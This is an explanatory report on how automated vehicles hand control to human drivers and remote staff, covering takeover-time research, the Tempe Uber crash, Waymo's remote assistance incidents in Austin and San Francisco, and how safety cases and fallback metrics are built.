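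Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how drivers resume control when there is no hurry. They had 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, hand over and resume control of a simulated car travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, after either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading made the responses slower and more variable.

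Under Regulation No. 157, a driver that slow would find the car already stopping, although the stronger warnings might have prompted a quicker response. Eriksson worries that designers will copy the short lead times from emergency experiments into routine handovers. He warns that drivers given only seven seconds may swerve or brake harshly when there is nothing to avoid.

Average takeover times also hide the slow drivers who matter most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about one driver in 12 would need more than seven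 seconds, and about one in 80 would need more than ten. These are only rough estimates, but one in 80 is not negligible for a carmaker with 100,000 customers.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing where to steer. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish being physically ready to drive from beginning to control the car deliberately. In experiments they cite, the time drivers took to get ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. The time they took to begin deliberate control varied more. In one study of younger drivers with no other task, it rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

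Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. These movements are easy to measure, but a panicked swerve also counts as deliberate. Zhang and colleagues mention studies in which people under time pressure responded quickly and dangerously. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, since people respond fastest when they are closest to a crash.

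A safe handover therefore also needs some time after the first input. From the studies they tabulate, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further margin of 6 seconds in the recommended designs, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Individual recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The ten-second provision in Regulation No. 157 looks reasonable against the 8.65-second figure, but some drivers and situations will need more time.

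A driver who is looking at a hazard may still not respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put 76 drivers in real cars on a test track, with automation that was highly reliable but required supervision. After about half an hour, a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it, many apparently because they expected the car to handle it. Their supervisory role was closer to Level 2 than Level 3, but the result shows that gaze direction, as measured by a camera, is weak evidence that a driver will respond.

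### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash without hurting anyone, and they are probably a good guide to which conditions slow people down. They are less reliable for measuring exactly how many seconds a driver needs. Participants could be slower than they would be on the road because they don't fear being killed, or faster because they know something is going to happen.

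The length of the tests also matters. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a commuter might go months between unexpected requests from a Level 3 system. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), as summarised by the human-factors site Visual Expert, argue that takeover tests are too short for people to become bored or tired, or to develop the trust that leads to complacency. Long-term users may also lose some of their driving skill.

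Some experiments leave out the worst responses, because a participant who never takes over has no takeover time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the average too low, and say their analysis cannot be used to estimate crash risk or set a generally safe time budget.

Data from real roads have the opposite weakness. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. But these were test drivers whose job was to supervise a prototype, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been absorbed in a film for 40 minutes would take over.

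### The crash in Tempe

Even a person whose only job is to watch can fail to take over in time. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

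| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her while the car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her; the software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | The software predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane |
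| 2.6 | Bicycle | It still did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | It found her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The safety driver looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
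| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions for this prediction, so it kept losing the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

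Those engineers had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the safety driver time to act. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, leaving any further action to the driver. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph.

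Arizona later prosecuted the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone and repeatedly looking down during the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At 44 mph, someone who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time, and the alert sounded too late for any driver to help.

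The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had stopped using two-person crews months earlier. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. The company also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

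Engineered predictability failed in Tempe because the software could not handle an ordinary hazard and Uber had switched off an independent system that might have. Human fallback also failed, because nobody had made sure the safety driver was watching. Each failure made the other more dangerous, because the engineers could justify weaker braking by pointing to the safety driver, who had become used to rarely having to intervene.

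### Watching the driver, warning earlier and adding a second person

After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member, began monitoring safety drivers in real time, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It also ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, but the result suggests that better software could have done more than any improvement in the safety driver's reactions.

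Driver monitoring is still worth having. It can detect a driver who is asleep, out of the seat or looking at a phone, and a live warning is much more useful than footage that nobody reviews. Monitoring with live warnings would probably have helped in Tempe. It is less effective against the problem in Victor's experiment, where people were looking in the right direction but expected the car to act.

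A car can give a longer warning only if it detects the problem early enough, which it cannot do when an obstacle appears unexpectedly. At 130 km/h, giving drivers the 8.65 seconds calculated from Liang and colleagues' review would require the car to detect a problem 312 metres ahead. Drivers may also treat very early warnings as false alarms if they see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. This is promising for drivers holding a phone, because a camera can identify them. But a wrong prediction could give a short warning to a driver who needs a longer one, so designers would still need to set a generous minimum.

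A second person in a test car can share the work and notice when the driver stops watching. But each may also relax because the other is there. How they divide the work matters as much as how many people there are, since a colleague who spends the trip logging data on a laptop isn't watching the road. Private buyers can't be required to bring a trained colleague on every drive.

### Avoiding Level 3

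Some companies have decided not to rely on drivers to take over. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, let employees use an early motorway system that they were supposed to supervise. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that cameras had recorded employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company gave up on supervised driving and concentrated on cars that never need the passenger to drive.

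Carmakers have sold or leased few Level 3 systems. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit there to 95 km/h. It also offered a slower version in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a 60 km/h system for its 7 Series. These speeds are well below the 130 km/h that Regulation No. 157 allows. At 95 km/h, a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds.

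By early 2026 the European market for Level 3 systems was shrinking. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class that January, after modest demand for the expensive system, and BMW reportedly planned to do the same with the revised 7 Series. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, according to Reuters. China, meanwhile, approved two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Designated companies, rather than private buyers, were to operate them.

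Cost and weak demand are enough to explain the withdrawals, so the withdrawals don't prove that the handovers were unsafe. If buyers get a more capable Level 2 system instead, the human is still the fallback. Such a system may handle city streets as well as motorways, but its driver has to notice a failure without a guaranteed warning and respond at once. Given the evidence on vigilance and complacency, this can be harder than answering a transition demand. Avoiding Level 3 solves the takeover problem only if the alternative car performs its own fallback or leaves the driver enough to do to stay involved.

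### Planned handovers and sudden emergencies

A driver can reasonably serve as the fallback at the end of a motorway. The car can predict when it will reach the exit, so it can tell the driver about the handover a minute ahead, which is 2.2 kilometres at 130 km/h, and formally demand it later. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average to take over. That would be far too slow in an emergency but is acceptable here, provided that the car can still stop somewhere suitable if the driver never responds.

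The safety calculation should not include the driver when a hazard is only a few seconds away. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact, so even an alarm at the moment of detection would have given a distracted driver less than the 8.65 seconds reported in Liang and colleagues' review. An attentive driver may still prevent such a crash, and the car should let them try, but its maker needs evidence that the car can brake or steer on its own.

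The difficult cases lie between these two, when the automation has failed so badly that it may not be able to drive for another ten seconds. A driver who has been reading is then likely to have to take control of a damaged car at speed, with less time than an ordinary handover allows. The car cannot warn the driver sooner if the fault gave no earlier sign. The remaining option is to fit enough backup braking, steering and sensing for the car to keep control until it has stopped, which is most of what a Level 4 car would need on the same road.

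## Can remote staff serve as the fallback?

A car that can keep control until it has stopped does not need anyone in the driver's seat, but the companies that run such cars still employ people to help from a distance. These remote staff avoid some of the problems of a Level 3 driver because they are trained and at work, and they do not have to switch suddenly from watching a film to steering. But they see the road only through the car's sensors, they depend on a radio link, and a few dozen of them may serve thousands of cars.

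### From the car's question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. A typical request has four steps:

1. The ADS meets a situation that it cannot interpret with enough confidence, and sends a question. A company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* says that the question is often multiple choice.
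2. An agent receives the question and looks at the car's camera feeds and other sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.
3. The agent chooses an answer or suggests what the car could do.
4. The ADS evaluates the reply and either uses or rejects it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) makes clear that agents do not watch particular cars between requests. They can therefore help only with problems the car has detected. They also begin each request without context, and have to work out from a few images where the car is and what is happening around it.

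Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The difference hardly matters for a stopped car. If an agent needs ten seconds to assess the scene and answer, the exchange takes 10.3 seconds with an American centre and 10.5 with a foreign one. The agent's ten seconds matter more. A pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts on the answer.

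### Driving from a distance

In remote driving, delay affects every movement of the wheel. The operator sees where the car was a moment ago, and the car receives each command a moment after the operator sends it. If the car drifts, the operator notices and corrects it late, and may steer too far because the first correction seems to have had no effect. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American developers, cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

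The danger depends heavily on speed, as simple arithmetic shows:

| Speed | Distance travelled in 0.3 seconds | Distance travelled if the link fails for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 9 m |
| 30 mph | 4 m | 27 m |
| 65 mph | 9 m | 58 m |

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph. In its letter, quoted by Futurism, the company calls direct control "the final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed, and says this control lets it move a car promptly out of a bad position. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, two Chinese operators, also use remote staff who can drive.

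The argument for allowing some remote driving is that an adviser cannot always get a car to move. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A remote worker who could drive the car ten metres at walking pace would be useful then.

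A low speed limit makes remote driving much safer, but the car must still stop by itself if the link fails, and it can injure a pedestrian even at 10 mph. At motorway speed, a remote driver would have to understand the scene and take over in a few seconds, as a Level 3 driver must, but without feeling the car move and with a network delay.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He asked each of them 14 questions about its remote staff. Their answers on delay varied widely:

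| Company | One-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the United States, 250 ms abroad | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey concluded, fairly, that each company was in effect setting its own safety threshold, but the figures do not show that any threshold is unsafe. The 300-millisecond warning concerns remote driving, and his office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

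Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time is often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Markey treats this as an admission that the cars depend on people. But if the car can stop somewhere acceptable without advice, this shows only that finishing a trip may depend on remote staff, not that safety does.

Markey also objected to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of its agents work there and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents must hold a local driving licence rather than an American one, and Futurism adds that they must meet a standard of English. Markey wants all remote staff to have passed an American driving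 test. Agents may well have to apply American traffic law, which differs from Philippine law, although a licence would not prove that they can interpret a scene through a camera.

#### How often people help

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Tesla said the answer would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings suspects that companies withhold the figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are", as she told Wired in remarks quoted by Futurism.

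Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The website Human Progress takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input.

The figure implies a limit on how much help the cars can receive. Seventy agents working every minute of the week could answer about 700,000 one-minute requests. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so they could receive at most about one answer every six miles, or two per ride, on average. If requests take a minute, the real rate must be lower, because agents are sometimes idle and some of them deal with collisions, police and towing instead. Shorter requests would raise the limit.

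So remote staff are not steering the 3,000 cars. But the staffing figure is consistent with one request for help every 20 miles or one every 2,000 miles, and those rates would imply very different levels of autonomy.

The number of requests alone could mislead readers too. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) points out that without expert review, nobody can be certain a stopped car needed the help it received. The car might have moved off by itself a few seconds later. This is a reason to publish the number with an explanation of what the requests were for, rather than withhold it.

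Comparisons between companies need similar care, because a remote safety officer who supervises cars has a different job from an agent who answers questions. Human Progress contrasts Waymo's ratio with the one officer for every three vehicles that Chinese regulators long required. It also cites the Chinese company Pony.ai, which reported one for every 20 in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30. Having more vehicles per person may reflect a narrower job as well as better cars.

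The figure of 70 agents also dates from February, and the fleet has grown since. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty at all times.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. On the day he published the findings, he also announced that he was preparing legislation on where these staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is permitted and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

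### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, that suggests this protection has a gap. The account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

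The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car overtook it and passed the bus. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car's first response was correct, and a person's advice led it to change that response. This was one of the wrong interventions, w in the earlier calculation, that a human fallback adds. Waymo had recalled its software the month before because its cars were passing school buses without any such advice, so the incident does not show that machines are good at this task and people are bad at it. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning.

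Markey asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent's location makes a slow overseas connection an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, so the cause might be a poor camera view, an image from before the lights came on, a badly worded question or carelessness.

Whatever the reason for the "No", the car could have rejected it and did not. A car is best able to reject advice that it can check directly. If an agent tells it to go and its sensors show a cyclist in front of the bumper, the software has reason to refuse. But a car sends a question about a bus's signals because its software is not confident of the answer, so it has little basis for overruling the reply.

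Software could still give the answer less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ADS puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

Nobody should pass a school bus when there is a one-in-three chance that its signals are on. Even if agents were right 99 per cent of the time, the chance would still be about 8 per cent. If the car combined the agent's answer with its own evidence, instead of treating the answer as final, it would stay where it was and perhaps ask a second agent.

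The two possible errors also differ greatly in severity. A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, whereas the car would only have waited behind the stop line for another minute after a mistaken "Yes". Designers can therefore require more evidence for advice to proceed than for advice to wait. Doing so leaves more cars stationary and gives the agents more work, which became a serious problem in San Francisco.

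### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo published a short account of the 20 December 2025 blackout within days. Its later filing to the Californian regulator and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describe the day in more detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
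| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the electricity substation where the outage began, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
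| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo confirms that the requests queued. A car that requests confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent replies, so when replies slowed, some cars stayed at the junction. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the scale of the blackout had combined with the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals.

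Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo recorded as needing outside help. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning authority, and KQED both report this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although one car could stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining 60 or so, somebody had to fetch the car.

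Lost connections may have contributed to the delays. A Waymo spokesperson said two days later that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The January filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention connectivity. Bryant Walker Smith suggested at the time, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the cars might also have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which a system that deals with each car separately would not do.

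Smith, a legal scholar, also doubts that a car is really Level 4 if it pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not, and stays there until someone answers. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. This is a strong point, because stopping at a junction to wait for an answer is a poor substitute for a fallback that the car performs alone.

#### The second queue

The stopped cars also created work for San Francisco's 911 dispatchers, who received about 40 per cent more calls than usual that day, mostly for reasons unrelated to Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. Those calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold. The agency that runs the city's buses and trams counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.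 Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, and one of these delayed a vehicle for 41 minutes.

The SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete, because staff were busy helping people rather than documenting robotaxis, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also mentions an earlier warning sign from 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

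Philip Koopman called the December episode an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Cummings argued that it showed the need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more information about why a signal is dark and send fewer requests to remote staff. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency.

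According to the SFCTA, the company's representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. KQED reports that they also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

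The mass stoppages continued on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Nobody has publicly established whether a shortage of remote staff played any part. The mayor asked the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions as well as ordinary ones.

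### How many cars one person can support

A well-staffed operation can quickly fall behind, as the example below shows. It assumes 3,000 cars, 70 agents and requests that each occupy an agent for one minute. The rates of demand are invented.

If each car sends one request an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and keep 50 agents busy. The other 20 agents cover moments when several requests arrive together. Under the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, only about one request in 200 would have to wait.

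If each car sends two requests an hour, 100 arrive every minute. The 70 agents can answer only 70 of them, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 1,800 after an hour.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that cars waiting for an answer keep sending new requests. In practice, a car stuck at a junction is unlikely to have a second question until someone has answered the first. As more cars wait, fewer are left to send requests. The queue levels off when only 2,100 cars are still moving, because they send 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, are standing still, with 70 receiving help and 830 waiting about 12 minutes each.

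Longer requests increase the number of agents needed, just as more frequent ones do. An agent may need two minutes instead of one to assess a gridlocked junction in the dark. If every request took two minutes, the fleet would need 100 agents even at one request per car per hour.

A problem affecting only part of the fleet could also overwhelm the agents. Suppose 829 of the 3,000 cars are in a blacked-out city while the rest operate normally elsewhere and keep 36 agents busy. The remaining 34 agents can keep up only if each affected car sends no more than about 2.5 requests an hour. A car could easily exceed that rate if it crosses a junction where the traffic lights are out every few minutes.

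The number of cars that one agent can support is therefore

n = 60u / (λs),

where u is the fraction of time that the agent spends answering, λ is the number of requests per car per hour, and s is the length of a request in minutes. With u at 0.7 and one one-minute request an hour, an agent can support 42 cars, which happens to be close to Waymo's ratio in February. If a blackout produces five two-minute requests an hour, the same agent can support four. An average staffing ratio says very little about the second case, because the formulas behind it assume that cars get into difficulty independently of one another.

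The formula also treats agents as if they answered equally well all day. An agent with hundreds of cars waiting may hurry, and a wrong "No" about a school bus is worse than a late answer. An agent with almost nothing to do may become distracted, like the volunteers in Cummings's experiment, and be slow to notice a request. To justify its ratio, a company would have to measure its agents' speed, and also their accuracy at different rates of work and at different points in a shift. Remote driving allows far less sharing of staff, because a person steering one car cannot help another.

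Hiring enough agents for the worst day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Operators can keep some staff on call, but those staff take time to arrive, and in the example the queue reaches more than four-fifths of its full length within an hour. Operators can act faster by stopping new trips as soon as requests start to climb and taking cars off the road while they can still move. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its surge began. Agents on duty can also deal first with a car that is blocking an ambulance or one at the front of a line of stranded robotaxis.

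Waymo's most promising change was to make its cars less likely to need confirmation at a dark traffic signal. Each type of question that engineers can safely eliminate lets an agent support more cars, even on the worst days. It also leaves agents more time for ambulances, police officers and overturned lorries. Agents are not a reliable fallback for anything more urgent, because the car cannot predict whether their answer will take ten seconds or twelve minutes.

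## Can predictability be demonstrated?

Drivers and remote agents often react too slowly in an emergency, so the car has to reach a safe state by itself, and its maker has to show that it will. Makers usually do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the new UN rules require. It states a claim, presents evidence such as test results and engineering analyses, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

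Take the claim that a car stops safely after losing its main computer. It is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices the failure in time | Tests in which engineers cut the computer's power, freeze it or corrupt its output | A kind of failure that nobody tried |
| A backup computer takes over | Wiring diagrams and tests of the switch | A power supply or software fault that both computers share |
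| The backup can still steer and brake | Track tests at different speeds and loads | Worn brakes or ice |
| The backup finds an acceptable place to stop | Simulations and recorded journeys | A long bridge with no hard shoulder |
| The stop does not endanger anyone else | Track tests with other vehicles, and studies of how drivers behind respond | A driver following too closely |

The argument connects these claims. The car stops safely only if all five hold. If each holds 99 per cent of the time when the earlier ones hold, the car stops safely about 95 per cent of the time. A critic can attack the evidence, perhaps because engineers tested only 30 failures, or the argument, perhaps because two computers assumed to be independent run the same code.

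ISO 26262 covers the failed computer, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) divides these hazards into faults in the specification and limits in performance. If the backup computer parks the vehicle across the exit of a fire station because its specification doesn't prohibit this, the specification is at fault. A camera that cannot make out the hard shoulder in heavy rain is an example of limited performance.

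UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole and does not prescribe a design. Shinde and colleagues describe it as a framework for evidence-based arguments about matters such as fallback performance. An assessor could use it to ask whether the maker of this car has considered the fire station.

These standards leave open how safe the car has to be. Nolte and colleagues found that UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles both require proof that a system is free of "unreasonable" risk, but neither defines risk. Both call a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This comparison is demanding because crash statistics normally cover all drivers, including careless and drunk ones.

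### What each kind of test can establish

In simulation, engineers can make the main computer fail a million times, in every kind of traffic, without hurting anyone. Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated vehicles move. The sample also consists of crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

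Track tests use real tyres, brakes and electronics, so they can show whether the simulator's stopping distances and delays are right. But they are slow and expensive, and they include only the unexpected events that testers set up.

In *fault injection*, engineers break something on purpose in simulation, on a test bench or in a moving car. This gives the most direct evidence of what happens when a computer fails, since real failures should be too rare to wait for. It covers only the faults that engineers think of, and the number of tests limits what they can conclude. If a car stops safely in all of 30 tests, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is at least about 90 per cent. To show 99 per cent, they need about 300 tests without a failure, and to show 99.9 per cent, about 3,000, all under comparable conditions.

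Road tests can expose a car to situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as a rolling roadblock. But they are a poor way to study rare failures, because engineers may drive for years without seeing one.

### Scoring the fallback and the car's behaviour

Shinde and colleagues, some of them employees of a truck-automation company, propose that developers report this evidence in a common form. The proposal has not been adopted as a standard.

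One of the proposal's two measures is *transferability*, the vehicle's ability to switch to its fallback in time without creating new hazards. For each test, engineers would record the response times and stopping place, along with the operating conditions, fault, traffic scene, type of stopping manoeuvre and time available.

The test results place a system in one of four classes, from T0 (the best) to T3. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, not on the observed success rate. A car that succeeds in 294 out of 300 tests has a lower bound of about 96 per cent, which supports a stronger claim than 30 successes out of 30, where the lower bound is only about 90 per cent.

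The gap between the designed and the achievable class then becomes a number:

ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed

Suppose engineers designed a car to pull onto the hard shoulder, which is typical of class T1. On a bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is typical of T2, so the gap is 1. Shinde and colleagues regard such gaps as normal early in testing. They worry that a developer might hide the bridge result in an average that also covers hundreds of miles of road with a clear shoulder.

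The other measure, *Predictability* in the sense of motion that other people can anticipate, combines four checks:

- whether the vehicle moves in a way that is usual for the situation
- whether its intention becomes clear early enough
- whether its indicators and brake lights agree with its movements
- whether it brakes or swerves abruptly for no visible reason

The check on intention uses a score of 1 − H / log N, where N is the number of actions the vehicle might take next and H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about which one it will take. If a pedestrian thinks a car is equally likely to yield or keep going, the score is 0. If the pedestrian is 90 per cent sure that it will yield, the score is 0.53, and if they are certain, it is 1. The pedestrian must also understand the car's intention early enough to respond. If they must commit to crossing four seconds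 after seeing the car and need 1.5 seconds to respond, they have 2.5 seconds to understand its intention.

The worst of the four results sets the Predictability class, from P0 to P3. Shinde and colleagues would combine this with the Transferability class into a score on the existing controllability scale. P0 and P1 add nothing to the T number, P2 adds one and P3 adds two, up to a maximum of C3. A car that reliably pulls over (T1) but confuses cyclists at certain junctions (P2) would therefore score C2. Shinde and colleagues call the formula illustrative and say standardising it would require calibration against data on real hazardous events.

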